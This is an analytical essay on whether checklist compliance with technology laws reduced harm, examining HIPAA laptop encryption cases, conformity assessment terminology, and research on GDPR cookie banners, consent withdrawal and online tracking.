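# Did checklist compliance with technology laws reduce harm? Evidence from privacy, accessibility and security, and what it predicts for AI

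## How a legal duty becomes a checklist, and how to tell whether it reduced harm

Laws on technology usually start from a broad goal, such as keeping patients' records private or letting blind people use a website. It is hard to check whether a firm has met such a goal, so regulators, standards bodies and large customers break it down into items that the firm can tick off, declare or have certified. A firm that satisfies the items has, for most practical purposes, met its duty. Checklist compliance means meeting a legal or contractual duty by satisfying a fixed list of items, whether or not this reduces the harm the duty was meant to prevent.

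A checklist lets a small firm see what it has to do and an inspector see what to inspect. Researchers have gathered data on whether checklists also protect anyone, covering cookie banners, accessible websites, hospital security and a few other fields. The question matters now because the European Union's AI Act relies on conformity assessment, the procedure by which a firm shows that a product meets stated requirements, for the AI systems it classes as high-risk.

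### From the law to the laptop

The path from a law to its result has seven stages: the legal goal, the written requirement, the checklist item, the evidence shown, the control in daily operation, the exposure to risk, and the harm. The duty of American hospitals to encrypt their laptops illustrates all seven.

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) requires hospitals to protect the confidentiality of electronic patient records. In 2003 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) turned that duty into written requirements, the Security Rule. One provision covers encryption, which scrambles files so that only someone with the key or password can read them. The US government's online code of regulations, the eCFR, gives the text in *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*: "Implement a mechanism to encrypt and decrypt electronic protected health information".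 The rule marks this provision as "addressable" rather than "required", so a hospital did not have to encrypt as a regular practice if its own risk analysis did not justify it. HHS complained in *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), a proposal to tighten the rule, that some organisations treat addressable provisions as if they were optional.

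A form narrows the requirement further. In *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, the economists Miller and Tucker (2011) studied 4,325 US hospitals using an industry survey. It recorded whether each hospital was currently using encryption, but not how widely, or whether the encryption covered stored files or only messages. By 2008, about 57% of the hospitals answered yes, which could mean one encrypted laptop or a thousand.

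The next step is to show evidence of compliance, and a policy is easier to produce than an encrypted machine. The M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas had had written encryption policies since 2006, according to an HHS announcement reproduced in *Judge rules in favor of OCR and requires a Texas cancer center* (2018). Its own risk analyses had also rated the lack of device encryption as a high risk. The centre could also cite an agreement that staff signed, encryption devices it had handed out and a tool for encrypting individual files, according to Mondaq's *Fines For HIPAA Security Rule Violations Found Unjustified By Fifth Circuit*.

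Daily practice was different. In 2012 a thief took an unencrypted laptop from an employee's home, and a trainee and a visiting researcher each lost an unencrypted USB drive. An administrative law judge found only "half-hearted and incomplete efforts" in the years before these losses. The centre began encrypting laptops in bulk only in May 2012, after the theft, according to *Why this case doesn't mean game over for HIPAA data security enforcement* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Ice Miller's *MD Anderson Dodges $4.3M HIPAA Penalty* (2021) reports that the centre had encrypted 98% of its 33,385 computers by January 2013.

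That figure is a count of machines and doesn't measure exposure, which here means the amount of readable patient data on devices that can go missing. Exposure depends on what data the several hundred remaining computers hold. The one laptop stolen in 2012 held data on 29,021 people, according to the law professor Daniel Solove's blog, TeachPrivacy.

Harm comes last, when somebody uses a patient's details to commit fraud or an employer learns of a diagnosis. A missing laptop makes this possible but does not prove that it happened. The law firm ZwillGen's note *Fifth Circuit Narrowly Interprets HIPAA Encryption and Disclosure Rules* (2021) draws the same distinction from the court case that followed: losing a device does not establish that anyone outside the hospital saw the data.

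In that case HHS had fined M.D. Anderson $4.3 million, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the fine in January 2021. According to HHS, the court held that the rule does not specify how effective an encryption mechanism must be, and that a hospital might even create "a mechanism" by directing employees to sign an agreement to encrypt their devices. On that reading, M.D. Anderson had met the written requirement even though the stolen laptop, kept at an employee's house, was unencrypted. HHS disagrees, and IAPP's commentary objects that the rule obliges a hospital to *implement* a mechanism, which a signature alone does not do. That is a good objection, but the court might well have struck down the fine anyway. Justia's *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS* (2021), a summary of the ruling, lists four independent grounds for it, including the size of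 the penalty and HHS's uneven treatment of different hospitals. Solove's complaint that HHS should have specified how effective the mechanism had to be seems more useful to anyone drafting a rule. The rule's wording had not changed by July 2026.

### Who checks what

Someone has to state that a hospital has completed the checklist, and the value of that statement depends on who checked beforehand and what they examined.

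A *self-declaration* is a regulated party's own statement that it complies with the rules, made with no outside check. The hospital's security officer looks at the hospital's own records and writes that its laptops are encrypted, and nobody else inspects the laptops.

An *attestation* is a formal statement to an authority or a customer that requirements are met, usually tied to a payment or a contract. The hospital still does the checking, but the recipient can withhold money or pursue the hospital later if the statement is false. That threat may make the security officer check more carefully, though it does not require anyone else to check the machines.

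In *certification*, a third party assesses the hospital and then issues the statement of conformity. How much this adds depends on the assessment. An auditor might read the encryption policy and interview two managers, or might pick fifty laptops at random and try to read their disks. Either audit can lead to a certificate, and even the more thorough one only shows the state of those laptops on the day they were tested.

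The terms change meaning between settings, which causes confusion. In the international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000:2020, as reproduced on Gaia-X's *Attestation* page, "attestation" covers both a first party's declaration about itself and certification by a third party. The resulting assurance does not in itself provide a legal guarantee, according to an accompanying note. *BS EN ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity assessment*, from the British standards body BSI, lists second parties, such as customers, as possible assessors alongside first and third parties.

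Regulators also blur these terms. New York's financial regulator requires firms to file an annual "certification" of their cybersecurity, but the firm itself signs it, so it is in substance an attestation. Healthplex, an insurance agent, paid a $2 million fine in August 2025 after an intruder got into a mailbox of more than 100,000 emails. After the breach, the regulator alleged that Healthplex had not set up multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) for web access to its email, and treated the firm's certification as improper, according to Steptoe's *Three Key Takeaways from the NY DFS Healthplex Settlement*.

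### Two places where the chain breaks

Sociologists who study organisations call a gap between what an organisation professes and what it achieves "decoupling". For a long time, they mostly used the term for organisations that adopt a rule on paper but don't carry it out. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, called this policy-practice decoupling and distinguished it from means-ends decoupling, in which an organisation carries out the rule but the rule fails to produce its intended result.

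Policy-practice decoupling occurs in the middle of the chain, when an organisation has the requirement, the checklist item and the evidence but does not operate the control day to day. M.D. Anderson, for example, had an encryption policy in 2006 but still had an unencrypted laptop in 2012. HHS believes the problem is common. It cites a 2021 survey in which only half of the health-care security professionals who responded had encryption for data in transit across their whole organisation. It also says that in many of the breaches it investigated, full implementation of the rule might have prevented the breach or limited the damage. This second observation is weaker evidence because it covers only organisations that had a breach and leaves out hospitals with equally patchy encryption that were lucky enough to avoid one.

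Means-ends decoupling occurs at a later step, when a control works but does not reduce exposure or harm. Miller and Tucker describe a laptop stolen from a nurse's car in August 2006, containing the names, social security numbers and care details of 28,400 patients of Troy Beaumont Hospital in Michigan. The laptop was encrypted, and an auditor checking it the day before would have correctly marked it as compliant, but the nurse had kept the username and password with it.

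The two kinds of gap need different remedies. More inspection and heavier fines help with the first but not the second, which they may make worse. A hospital that expects an inspector to count encrypted laptops will spend its money on encrypting laptops, even if its records mostly leak through staff who are authorized to log in. *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts* comes close to showing both gaps at once. It compared firms with and without certified safety management systems and found a small group of certified firms that put in much less safety effort than uncertified ones. Another small group did plenty of the systematic paperwork but little of the specific preventive work, which the paper describes as possible window dressing.

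### Why certified firms can look safer than certification made them

If certified firms turn out to lose less data than uncertified ones, that would not by itself show that certification caused the difference, for three reasons.

Certified and uncertified firms may have differed before anybody was certified, a problem called selection. Careful firms can get a certificate easily because they already do most of what it requires. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) found that American establishments seeking certification to the workplace safety standard OHSAS 18001 already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones that did not seek it. Their cases then fell further after certification. The raw difference between certified and uncertified workplaces therefore reflected both selection and an effect of certification.

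Selection can also make protection look worse than it is, when the firms with the most to lose buy it first. In Miller and Tucker's data, hospitals with encryption software were *more* likely to appear in the news for losing data. The difference was 1.2 percentage points a year after controlling only for state and year. It fell to about 0.6 points after also controlling for hospital size, pay and similar characteristics, and to 0.4 after adding the hospital's other computer systems. Two thirds of the original difference therefore came from the kind of hospital that used encryption. The remaining difference was still sizeable against an average of 1.9% a year, and it persisted in a further test that used differences between state laws to isolate the effect of adoption. Miller and Tucker speculate that staff grow careless with machines they believe to be safe.

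Another explanation is that Miller and Tucker counted publicised data losses. Encryption keeps a thief from reading the data on a stolen laptop but doesn't prevent the theft, so this count misses much of the benefit one would expect. They answer that encryption keys also go missing, that insiders can read encrypted data anyway, and that hospitals often encrypt some files and leave others open. All of this is true, but their count still doesn't measure how many patients were harmed.

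Changes in reporting also make it hard to tell whether harm fell. A hospital that starts keeping an inventory of its laptops will notice when one disappears, so its recorded losses can rise in the same year its security improves. Recorded losses can also fall without any gain in safety. Many US states exempted encrypted data from their breach notification laws, some even when the thief had the key. From 2005 to 2008, the years Miller and Tucker studied, the country had no central official register of data losses, and they relied on volunteers who searched the news and requested state records.

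Finally, breaches are rare in any one year, so small studies have very few to count. At a rate of 1.9%, a group of 100 hospitals should expect about two publicised breaches a year and has roughly a 15% chance of having none. If certification halved the rate, a one-year comparison would need about 2,400 hospitals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

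The standard method for dealing with selection is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in the treated group with the change in an untreated one. For example, a study could follow 100 firms that obtain a certificate for laptop security and 100 that never do, and count the laptops with readable data that each group loses. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Invented figures | Losses in the year before | Losses in the year after | Change |
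|---|---|---|---|
| 100 certified firms | 20 | 16 | −4 |
| 100 uncertified firms | 42 | 40 | −2 |
| Gap between the groups | 22 | 24 | 2 |

A brochure would use the "year after" column: 16 losses against 40, or 60% fewer. But 22 of the 24 losses in that gap were there before anyone had a certificate. The certified firms improved by 4, the uncertified by 2 with no certificate at all, and so the estimated effect is

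(16 − 20) − (40 − 42) = −2.

If both groups would otherwise have changed by the same number of losses, the first group would have gone from 20 losses to 18 without certification. It went to 16, about 11% fewer than expected. Assuming the same percentage change instead gives a reduction of about 16%. With counts this small, either result could be due to chance.

Difference-in-differences assumes that, without the certificate, losses in both groups would have followed parallel trends, which nobody can check directly. The assumption fails when firms seek certification after an unusually bad year, because losses tend to fall after such a year anyway. Several years of earlier data allow a partial check, since they show whether the trends were parallel before certification. The method also doesn't solve the reporting problem. If certification makes firms notice more losses, reporting and security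 change at the same time, and the method can't separate their effects.

Evaluating a checklist means asking whether firms did the listed items, whether doing them changed anyone's exposure to risk, and whether fewer people were harmed. For the laptops, this means testing machines for encryption, measuring how much readable data still leaves the building, and tracing fraud or other injury to patients. The order matters because if most hospitals never encrypted their laptops, an unchanged rate of fraud is evidence about enforcement and doesn't show whether encryption would have worked.

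## Cookie consent banners: how many met the rules, and what changed that

Two European laws govern cookies, the small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Since an amendment in 2009, the ePrivacy Directive has required a site to get consent before it stores or reads anything on a visitor's device, unless the service strictly needs it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforceable since May 2018, sets the standard for that consent. Visitors must give it freely and for specific purposes, know what they are agreeing to, and take a clear action, so a pre-ticked box doesn't count. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Sites that earn money from targeted advertising have to ask for this consent, so they use banners. Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues (2025), in *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners*, argue that consent is the only legal basis for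 online tracking in Europe. They attribute the rush to put up banners around 2018 to fear of fines, since the GDPR barely changed what sites already had to do.

Many site owners get their banners from a consent management platform (CMP), which supplies ready-made banners and the software that records visitors' choices.

### What a banner has to do

Visitors and inspectors see the buttons. The software behind them has to hold back trackers (third-party code or cookies that record what a person does online), record the visitor's choice, pass it on and honour any later change to it.

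*Navigating Cookie Consent Violations Across the Globe* (Tang, Bui and Shin, 2025) describes how this works at two large CMPs, OneTrust and Cookiebot. The site's developer puts the CMP's code ahead of every other script on the page, then labels each tracker's script with a category such as analytics or advertising. The CMP's code blocks labelled scripts until the visitor accepts their category, but unlabelled scripts load without waiting for consent. The CMP also scans the site to list the cookies shown in the settings menu.

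Once the visitor clicks, the consent management platform (CMP) stores the answer in the browser. OneTrust uses its own cookie, which lists each category with a 1 for accepted or a 0 for refused. Many other CMPs use a common format designed by IAB Europe, the online advertising trade body. Advertising companies with code on the page can look up this record, or receive it with requests from the browser. According to Kancherla, Bielova and colleagues, in *Johnny Can’t Revoke Consent Either*, the format has no protection against tampering, so a company that receives the record could alter it and send it back.

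Withdrawal of consent takes the most work for a site. It has to let visitors return to the choice, overwrite the stored answer, stop the tracking and notify the companies it had told about the consent. Kancherla and colleagues read the GDPR as also requiring anyone holding data collected under that consent to delete it, even if the visitor doesn't ask, unless they have another legal ground for keeping it.

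### How many banners met the rules

In August and September 2024, Nouwens and colleagues used an automated browser to visit the most popular national websites in 31 countries, up to 10,000 in each, and collected data from 254,148 sites. They found a consent banner on 67% of these. Consent management platforms (CMPs) supplied two thirds of the banners, and three companies (Usercentrics, CookieYes and OneTrust) supplied 37% of the CMP banners.

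Their test for minimal compliance looked only at the first screen. A banner passed if:

- it had an accept and a reject option of similar visual prominence;
- no optional purpose was already ticked;
- it offered choices by purpose, or a settings button that presumably led to them.

Of the banners tested, 15% passed. The most common failure was a missing reject option (56% of banners), followed by no way to choose which purposes to allow (30%) and a reject option that was harder to see than "accept" (24%). Spain had the highest pass rate (28%) and Slovenia the lowest (3%). A manual check of 3,100 screenshots showed that the software rarely misread the buttons. The true rate of legal compliance is probably lower than 15%, because the test didn't cover whether trackers waited for consent or whether visitors could withdraw it.

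The test is also the researchers' own, and national regulators disagree about some of the rules behind it. The French authority treats closing a banner as a refusal, but the Swedish one does not. Denmark's regulator considers a green accept button an improper nudge, while few other regulators have commented on colour. Italy's guidelines discourage a refusal button on the first screen, although most European regulators want one wherever there is an accept button.

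*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used two public archives of old web pages to track how banners changed. It covered 11,364 sites from 30 countries at 25 points between September 2018 and September 2024. Among the 2,479 sites that showed a banner throughout, 73 (2.94%) had both an accept and a reject option in 2018, and 760 (30.66%) did by 2024.

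Archived pages are often incomplete, and in a manual check of 500 sites, the software had captured only 53% of the banners that a person could find. When it reported that a banner had no reject option, it was right 91.5% of the time, but it identified only 65.2% of the banners that lacked one. The banners it missed can't all have been counted as having a reject option, because the 2018 figure would then have been higher than 3%. Such errors affect a trend less than a level if they stay about the same from year to year. The share of CMP banners that the replay failed to capture did rise, from 41% to 50%, but that change is too small to produce a tenfold increase.

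The increase in banners with a reject option seems solid, but Dimova and colleagues' figure of 31% for 2024 is probably too low. They counted a reject option on any screen of the banner, yet Nouwens and colleagues found one on the first screen alone of 45% of banners that year. Gaps in the archives probably explain part of the low figure, and the sample may too, since it consists of sites that already had a banner in 2018.

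### Regulators or suppliers

The two teams disagree about what made banners better or worse. Nouwens and colleagues find little evidence that guidance or fines affected compliance, and point instead to the consent management platforms (CMPs). Dimova and colleagues find that regulators made a difference and CMPs contributed little.

Nouwens and colleagues compared sites at one point in time and estimated how much of the variance in compliance between sites each factor explained. The choice of consent management platform (CMP), which supplies the banner, explained 17.8%. Whether the national regulator had published guidance explained 0.8%, and the site's popularity explained 0.1%. A national history of fines had no detectable effect. Among banners from Shopify, which runs online shops, 65% passed, compared with 41% for OneTrust, 17% for Usercentrics, 8% for CookieYes and 4% for Osano.

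Dimova and colleagues found that, across 23 countries, average compliance was clearly higher where the regulator had published guidance on banners (a correlation of 0.62, where 1 would be a perfect match). Countries with more cookie cases also did better, but that link was weaker (0.42) and only just statistically significant. The main example of a change over time is France, where the data protection authority, the CNIL, sanctioned Google and Meta on 31 December 2021 because refusing cookies took more clicks than accepting them. By March 2022, 16% more French sites had a reject option, and a further 22% did by September, after Google had announced a new banner. The archives are public and anyone can redo the analysis, but one co-author, Vincent Toubiana, works at the CNIL, which the paper credits with success. The paper does also report that neither the CNIL's earlier recommendation nor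 the end of the grace period for following it, in March 2021, produced a similar jump.

The two papers' figures on guidance are much closer than their conclusions. Guidance is the same for every site in a country, so it can only explain differences between countries, which are a small part of the total variation between sites. Even in Spain, the best performer, 72% of banners failed. Differences between countries, including their regulators, account for about 2.5% of the variance between sites, according to a rough calculation from the country figures of Nouwens and colleagues. Guidance accounts for 0.8%, or about a third of what it could explain. This is equivalent to a correlation of a little under 0.6 between guidance and a country's compliance rate, almost the same as the 0.62 in the rival paper.

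This doesn't prove that guidance works, because a country that cares about privacy may have both a busy regulator and careful website owners. Some countries also don't fit the pattern. Slovakia had no guidance and no recorded cookie cases, yet came second of the 31 countries in the 2024 survey. The Netherlands had 14 cases and guidance from 2019, but only 9% of its banners passed.

Nouwens and colleagues warn that their finding on fines is weaker than it looks, because there is no complete list of fines and the effect may depend on their size and date. A comparison between countries can also miss a fine's effects in other countries. Google changed its banner across the EU after the French sanction. If other companies also changed theirs in response, compliance would have risen even in countries that had fined nobody, which would make fines look ineffective.

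The 17.8% for CMPs has the same selection problem, because site owners choose their CMP. A shoe shop has less reason to hide the reject button than a news site that sells advertising, and the two are likely to buy different products. The regression also seems to include all 270,369 sites on the original list, not just the 169,901 with a banner. If sites without a banner counted as failures without a CMP, part of the 17.8% only reflects that a site needs a banner to pass the test.

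The historical data have the same gaps between suppliers. In 2024, Dimova and colleagues found a reject option on 55% of banners from Cookiebot, 49% of those from OneTrust, 13% of those from the free product Cookies Consent, and 27% of those that site owners had built themselves. They argue that consent management platforms (CMPs) did not drive the rise in compliance. Compliance rose in much the same way with and without a CMP, and one supplier's customers never all switched together, which one might expect if the supplier had forced a change. OneTrust's rate rose from 33% to 47% between March 2021 and December 2022, while the campaign group noyb was sending complaints to hundreds of its customers. The threats went to the customers, so they, rather than OneTrust, probably made the changes.

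That argument is convincing for OneTrust but less so for Cookiebot. Cookiebot's banners improved most between June 2020 and December 2021, before the general rise of 2022, which looks more like the result of Cookiebot changing its product. Expecting every customer's banner to change at once is also a demanding test. If a CMP improved only its default settings, compliance would rise slowly as new customers arrived and old ones rebuilt their sites. Dimova and colleagues compared new customers with existing ones and found no sign of this, though many of their banners were missing from the archives.

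Both teams could be right, since one explains the level of compliance and the other explains how it changed. Pressure from regulators and campaigners may have led site owners to act, while the CMP they had bought determined how well their banners complied. The measured rate also depends on how compliance is defined. Denmark leads the historical ranking with a reject option on 61% of banners, but only 17% of Danish banners passed the stricter test on the first screen. A study could settle the question by following the same sites as they switched CMPs and recording when each CMP changed its defaults. If compliance jumped when the defaults changed, but not at similar sites using other CMPs, the CMP would be responsible. Both papers broadly recommend that regulators target CMPs as well as websites.

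### After the visitor clicks "reject"

Experiments have repeatedly found that more people refuse cookies when they can see a reject button, but the button protects them only if their refusal takes effect.

Tang and colleagues built a program called ConsentChk to test this. It opens a site in a clean browser, finds the cookie menu, refuses everything it can, reloads the page and visits other pages on the site. It then compares the cookies the browser actually sends with the CMP's list. The team found 1,793 popular English-language sites with banners from OneTrust or Cookiebot, and could analyse the behaviour of 1,312 of them. They visited each site ten times from each of eight places in October 2024.

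On visits from Ireland, 86% of sites used a cookie that the visitor had refused, 90% used one that was not on their list, and 3% listed the same cookie under both a refused and a permitted category. Overall, 96.18% of sites had at least one of these violations, compared with 97.72% on visits from Michigan, which has no general privacy law of this sort.

A site counted among the 96% with at least one violation if it mishandled a single cookie on one of ten visits. Sites set dozens of cookies, so even a small error rate makes a violation likely. A site that sets 25 cookies and has a 10% chance of mishandling each one has a 93% chance of at least one violation. The measure therefore can't distinguish a site with one forgotten cookie from a site that ignores refusals altogether. The sample also contains only customers of two suppliers, so the 96% doesn't describe websites in general.

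Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a violation in this sense does not necessarily break the law. The GDPR allows legal grounds other than consent, and the ePrivacy Directive exempts cookies that a service strictly needs from its consent requirement. The team tried to exclude harmless cookies by counting only those that seemed to contain personal information, but their filter also picked up long random-looking codes, which can appear in cookies that keep a shopper logged in. Detection was fairly reliable. When the team repeated the test by hand on small samples of sites, they confirmed about nine in ten of the cookies the program had flagged.

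The counts per cookie are more informative, and they are worse for the websites. Of the cookies that seemed to hold personal information, 43% were used despite a refusal and 47% were missing from the list, so visitors could not refuse them. These are not the rates we would expect if otherwise careful sites had each overlooked one script. An earlier and much larger study by Bouhoula and colleagues, cited by Tang and colleagues, used a different measure and found that 65% of sites probably collected data despite a refusal. A fair guess is that between 65% and 96% of sites have the problem, though the higher figure includes many trivial cases.

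The causes are mostly mundane. On Scientific American's website, the team refused "performance" cookies and Google Analytics loaded anyway. A manual inspection showed that sites had left some scripts outside the control of the consent management platform (CMP). The CMP's scanner misses other cookies because they come with embedded videos it never played, or because Cookiebot charges more to scan more pages. This is the same kind of policy-practice decoupling as M.D. Anderson's unencrypted laptop. The site has a banner and a stored record of the refusal, but nobody connected that record to all the trackers.

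A different failure occurs when a person visits more than one site. If someone accepts cookies on one site, an advertising company may store an identification number in their browser. When they open a second site that loads an image from the same company, the browser automatically sends the number with the request, before they have touched the second site's banner. In *Intractable Cookie Crumbs*, Rasaii, Dao and colleagues accepted the banners on half of 20,000 popular sites, then visited the other half with the same browser. On about 50% of the sites in the second half, the browser sent at least one such cookie to a tracker before any choice was made there.

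Clicking "reject" on the second site had no immediate effect, but about a quarter of these cookies stopped being sent after the page was reloaded. An inspector who tests each site with an empty browser, as most earlier studies did, would miss the problem because that browser has no old cookies to send.

How many people this affects depends on which browsers they use. Rasaii and colleagues used Firefox with its protection against cross-site cookies switched off, and Safari blocks such cookies by default. Chrome, which has about two thirds of the market, allows them by default. Few people accept banners on thousands of sites in a row, as the crawler did, but accepting them on a few sites can be enough to be affected. Ninety sites that made visitors either accept tracking or pay accounted for over 35% of the cookies in question. Sites with a CMP sent almost seven times as many as sites with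 their own banner. The CMPs may not be the cause, because sites that carry a lot of advertising are more likely to use one.

Many sites made it hard to withdraw consent or left cookies in place afterward. Kancherla and colleagues visited the world's 200 most popular sites from within the EU in 2024 and could load 158 of them. On a fifth, visitors needed two or more steps just to find the option to withdraw. On another fifth, they had to withdraw outside the site, for instance by clearing cookies in the browser's settings or by sending an email. Of the 120 sites where the team could compare cookies before and after withdrawal, 69 (57.5%) did not remove advertising and analytics cookies. Those cookies may not have been used after withdrawal, and the software that classified them sometimes mistakes a necessary cookie for an advertising one.

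The team also examined what happened to the record of a visitor's choice on a larger group of sites with CMPs. On 22 of the 136 sites that used the advertising industry's format and could be tested, the stored answer was still "yes" after the visitor had changed it to "no". On 101 sites (74%), at least some companies that had received the "yes" were not sent the "no" through the browser. Some of these may have learned of it through a direct connection between servers, which isn't visible from the browser. The team reported its findings to 23 companies. Three expressed interest in fixing the problem, six sent automated replies, and 14 did not answer.

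## What European privacy law did to tracking and to the harm from it

Most consent banners fail the legal test, and many sites go on tracking visitors who refuse. The GDPR could still have reduced tracking, because a site owner who has to list every tracker in a banner may decide that some aren't worth keeping. Researchers have measured the change by following websites through May 2018, when the GDPR took effect, and by visiting the same websites from different countries.

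### Before and after May 2018

*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2024) covers 294 websites over 32 months, from May 2017 to December 2019. The data came from WhoTracks.me, which collects reports from real users about the trackers they encounter. Sites counted as European if they had a domain such as .de or drew more visitors from the EU than from elsewhere. There were 67 of these, and the other 227 were the comparison group for a difference-in-differences estimate.

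| Average trackers per site | Year before the GDPR | 20 months after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 EU sites | 16.6 | 22.8 | +6.2 |
| 227 non-EU sites | 9.3 | 19.4 | +10.1 |

The "after" figures are calculated from the averages that Miller and colleagues give for the first year and for the whole period. Tracking grew in both groups, but EU sites each added about four fewer trackers than the other sites. If EU sites had added as many, they would have averaged 26.7 trackers, so the GDPR's estimated effect is a 14.8% reduction from that level.

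EU sites still had more trackers than the others before and after the law. *Did EU Data Laws Really Rein in Online Tracking?* (Miller, 2025), a summary for general readers, reverses this in a caption. It also gives the sample as 29,735 websites, but that larger group served only as a check on the main estimate.

The two groups started with very different numbers of trackers, so the comparison depends heavily on what would have happened without the GDPR. If non-EU sites were catching up with EU sites anyway, the estimate includes a slowdown the GDPR didn't cause. But if the number of trackers on EU sites would otherwise have grown by the same *percentage* as on non-EU sites, it would have reached about 35, and the reduction would be 34%.

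The comparison group may also have changed because of the law. A 2022 study by Peukert and colleagues, summarised by Miller and colleagues, found that non-EU sites with European visitors cut their trackers by 12.5%, compared with 7.9% for EU sites. If so, comparing the two groups would understate the GDPR's effect. Together, these problems leave the size of the effect uncertain but its direction fairly secure. The difference that remained over 20 months is useful evidence because earlier studies had found a drop in the first three months followed by a rebound.

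Trackers that both collect and share personal data account for 2.2 of the four. That is encouraging because the law mainly targeted these trackers, but the researchers had to classify trackers by what their providers' privacy policies disclosed. Advertising trackers fell only slightly. Counting trackers is also a crude way to measure exposure, because it treats an obscure analytics firm the same as Google, which tracks people on a large share of the web.

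Miller also reports that the number of trackers fell after Google received a €50 million fine in 2019, then rose again, so the effect of a fine can be temporary.

### The same websites seen from ten countries

In January 2025, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck visited the same 525 globally popular .com sites from rented servers in ten countries, which avoided the problem of comparing different sites (*Global Web, Local Privacy?*, 2026). An automated browser spent 60 seconds on each site without clicking anything, while an extension logged connections to known advertising, analytics and social media trackers. The main comparison uses the 420 sites that loaded in all ten countries.

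Sites made an average of 4.8 tracker connections when visited from Germany and Spain, 50.5% fewer than the 9.7 they made when visited from the other eight countries. The sites were the same in both cases, so differences between European and American websites can't explain the gap.

But it describes a visitor who ignores the banner, which EU law counts as a refusal. Yu and colleagues also accepted the banners by hand on a random sample of 36 of the sites and compared the results. Ignoring the banner meant 48.5% fewer connections than accepting it in Germany, compared with 21.1% fewer in California. A German visitor who clicks "accept" therefore encounters nearly twice as many trackers as one who does nothing, and loses much of the protection.

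A connection to a tracker also doesn't prove that the tracking company kept any data, and the count again misses tracking that runs between servers. Google, which operates many of these trackers, funded the research.

Yu and colleagues suggest that active enforcement explains why some privacy laws reduce tracking and others don't. Their own ratings allow a rough test.

| Country | Consent rule | Enforcement rating | Connections per site |
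|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Spain | Opt-in | High | 4.2 and 5.3 |
| Australia, US (California) | Opt-out | Medium | 11.2 and 11.7 |
| Canada | Opt-out | Medium | In between |
| South Korea | Opt-in | Medium | In between |
| Brazil, India, Singapore, South Africa | Opt-in | Low | In between |

An opt-in rule requires a site to get a visitor's consent before tracking them, while an opt-out rule lets it track them until they object. The only two countries with a high enforcement rating are both in the EU, so the data can't separate the effect of enforcement from that of the GDPR's wording, the ePrivacy Directive or the size of the European market. Outside the EU, the pattern is the opposite of what we would expect if enforcement reduced tracking. Australia and California have both more enforcement and more tracking than Brazil, India, Singapore and South Africa.

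The consent rule fits the figures a little better, because the two places with the most tracking both have opt-out rules. But Canada also has an opt-out rule, and its figure is similar to those of the opt-in countries with little enforcement. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they can show only a correlation between laws and tracking.

The study's best evidence for enforcement is where sites show consent banners. Of the 72 sites that showed one in exactly two countries, 68 did so in Germany and Spain. Brazil modelled its law closely on the GDPR, yet many companies that ask for consent in Germany don't ask in Brazil. Something other than the text of the law must explain the difference. The risk of a fine is a plausible explanation, although companies might also care more about their European business. Repeating the crawl from every EU member state would be a better test, because the law would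 stay the same while the regulators differed.

### What people choose when the banner is fair

If accepting a banner removes much of the protection, the law's effect depends on what visitors click. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, studied these choices in a randomised experiment with 563 people in the United States. Participants installed a browser extension that showed its own banner on the websites they visited, replacing any existing one. The extension passed their choice on to the site where it could, so the choices had real consequences.

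Participants first visited 20 assigned websites, then browsed as usual for a week. For each new site, the extension picked one of six banner designs at random. The baseline design showed equally prominent buttons for settings, accepting and rejecting. One variant hid "reject" behind the settings button and another hid "accept". The others changed the order of the buttons or greyed some out.

| Everyday browsing | Baseline | "Reject" hidden | "Accept" hidden |
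|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted all cookies | 61% | 66% | 18% |
| Rejected all cookies | 14% | 5% | 23% |
| Closed the banner | 22% | 24% | 52% |

The second and third columns add the estimated effects to the baseline. Hiding "reject" cut rejections by about two thirds, and by 74% on the assigned websites. Colour and order had much smaller effects. Moving "accept" to the top raised acceptance by 3.8 percentage points in everyday browsing, and also greying out the other buttons had no measurable additional effect.

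This suggests that regulators checking cookie banners should give missing reject buttons priority over the shade of the accept button. A missing reject button, the most common failure in Europe, changes what people do, whereas the shade, on which Denmark's regulator has taken a position, probably has very little effect.

Even a perfect banner only raises the share of visitors who refuse from about 5% to 14%, and most still accept. If six in ten visitors accepted in every country, and the German and Californian results for visitors who accept held elsewhere, the 50.5% gap in tracker connections would shrink to about a third. This calculation is rough because it relies on American behaviour and 36 websites, but the 50.5% figure clearly doesn't apply to the average European.

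Many participants also misunderstood what closing a banner does. American sites normally treat clicking the X as accepting cookies, but about 52% of participants believed it meant rejecting them. Another 22% believed it meant accepting them, and the rest didn't know.

### Which default serves people best

Farronato and colleagues then built a model to estimate how much each way of asking for consent is worth to users. They inferred the value people place on cookies from their choices, and put a dollar value on the nuisance of extra clicks using the time the clicks take and the participants' wages.

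Among consent banners that appear on every site, the best design shows all the options and treats closing the banner as acceptance. It beats current American practice by about $0.60 per user per week and is slightly better than the European norm, which treats closing the banner as refusal. Making sure people know what closing the banner does would add another $0.20.

Privacy advocates will dislike this result, and the GDPR wouldn't allow such a default. The reasoning behind it is still worth following. The model sorts users into three types and estimates how much each values accepting all cookies compared with rejecting them:

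- 45% are "acceptors", with a value of +2.66;
- 37% are "discerners", with a value of +1.21;
- 18% are "rejectors", with a value of −4.96.

Rejectors dislike tracking almost twice as much as acceptors like what comes with it, but there are far fewer rejectors. Weighting each group's value by its share of users gives an average of about +0.8. This calculation simplifies the full model, which also accounts for who closes banners and what they believe, but it shows why acceptance comes out ahead. The average would fall to zero if rejectors made up 29% of users instead of 18%.

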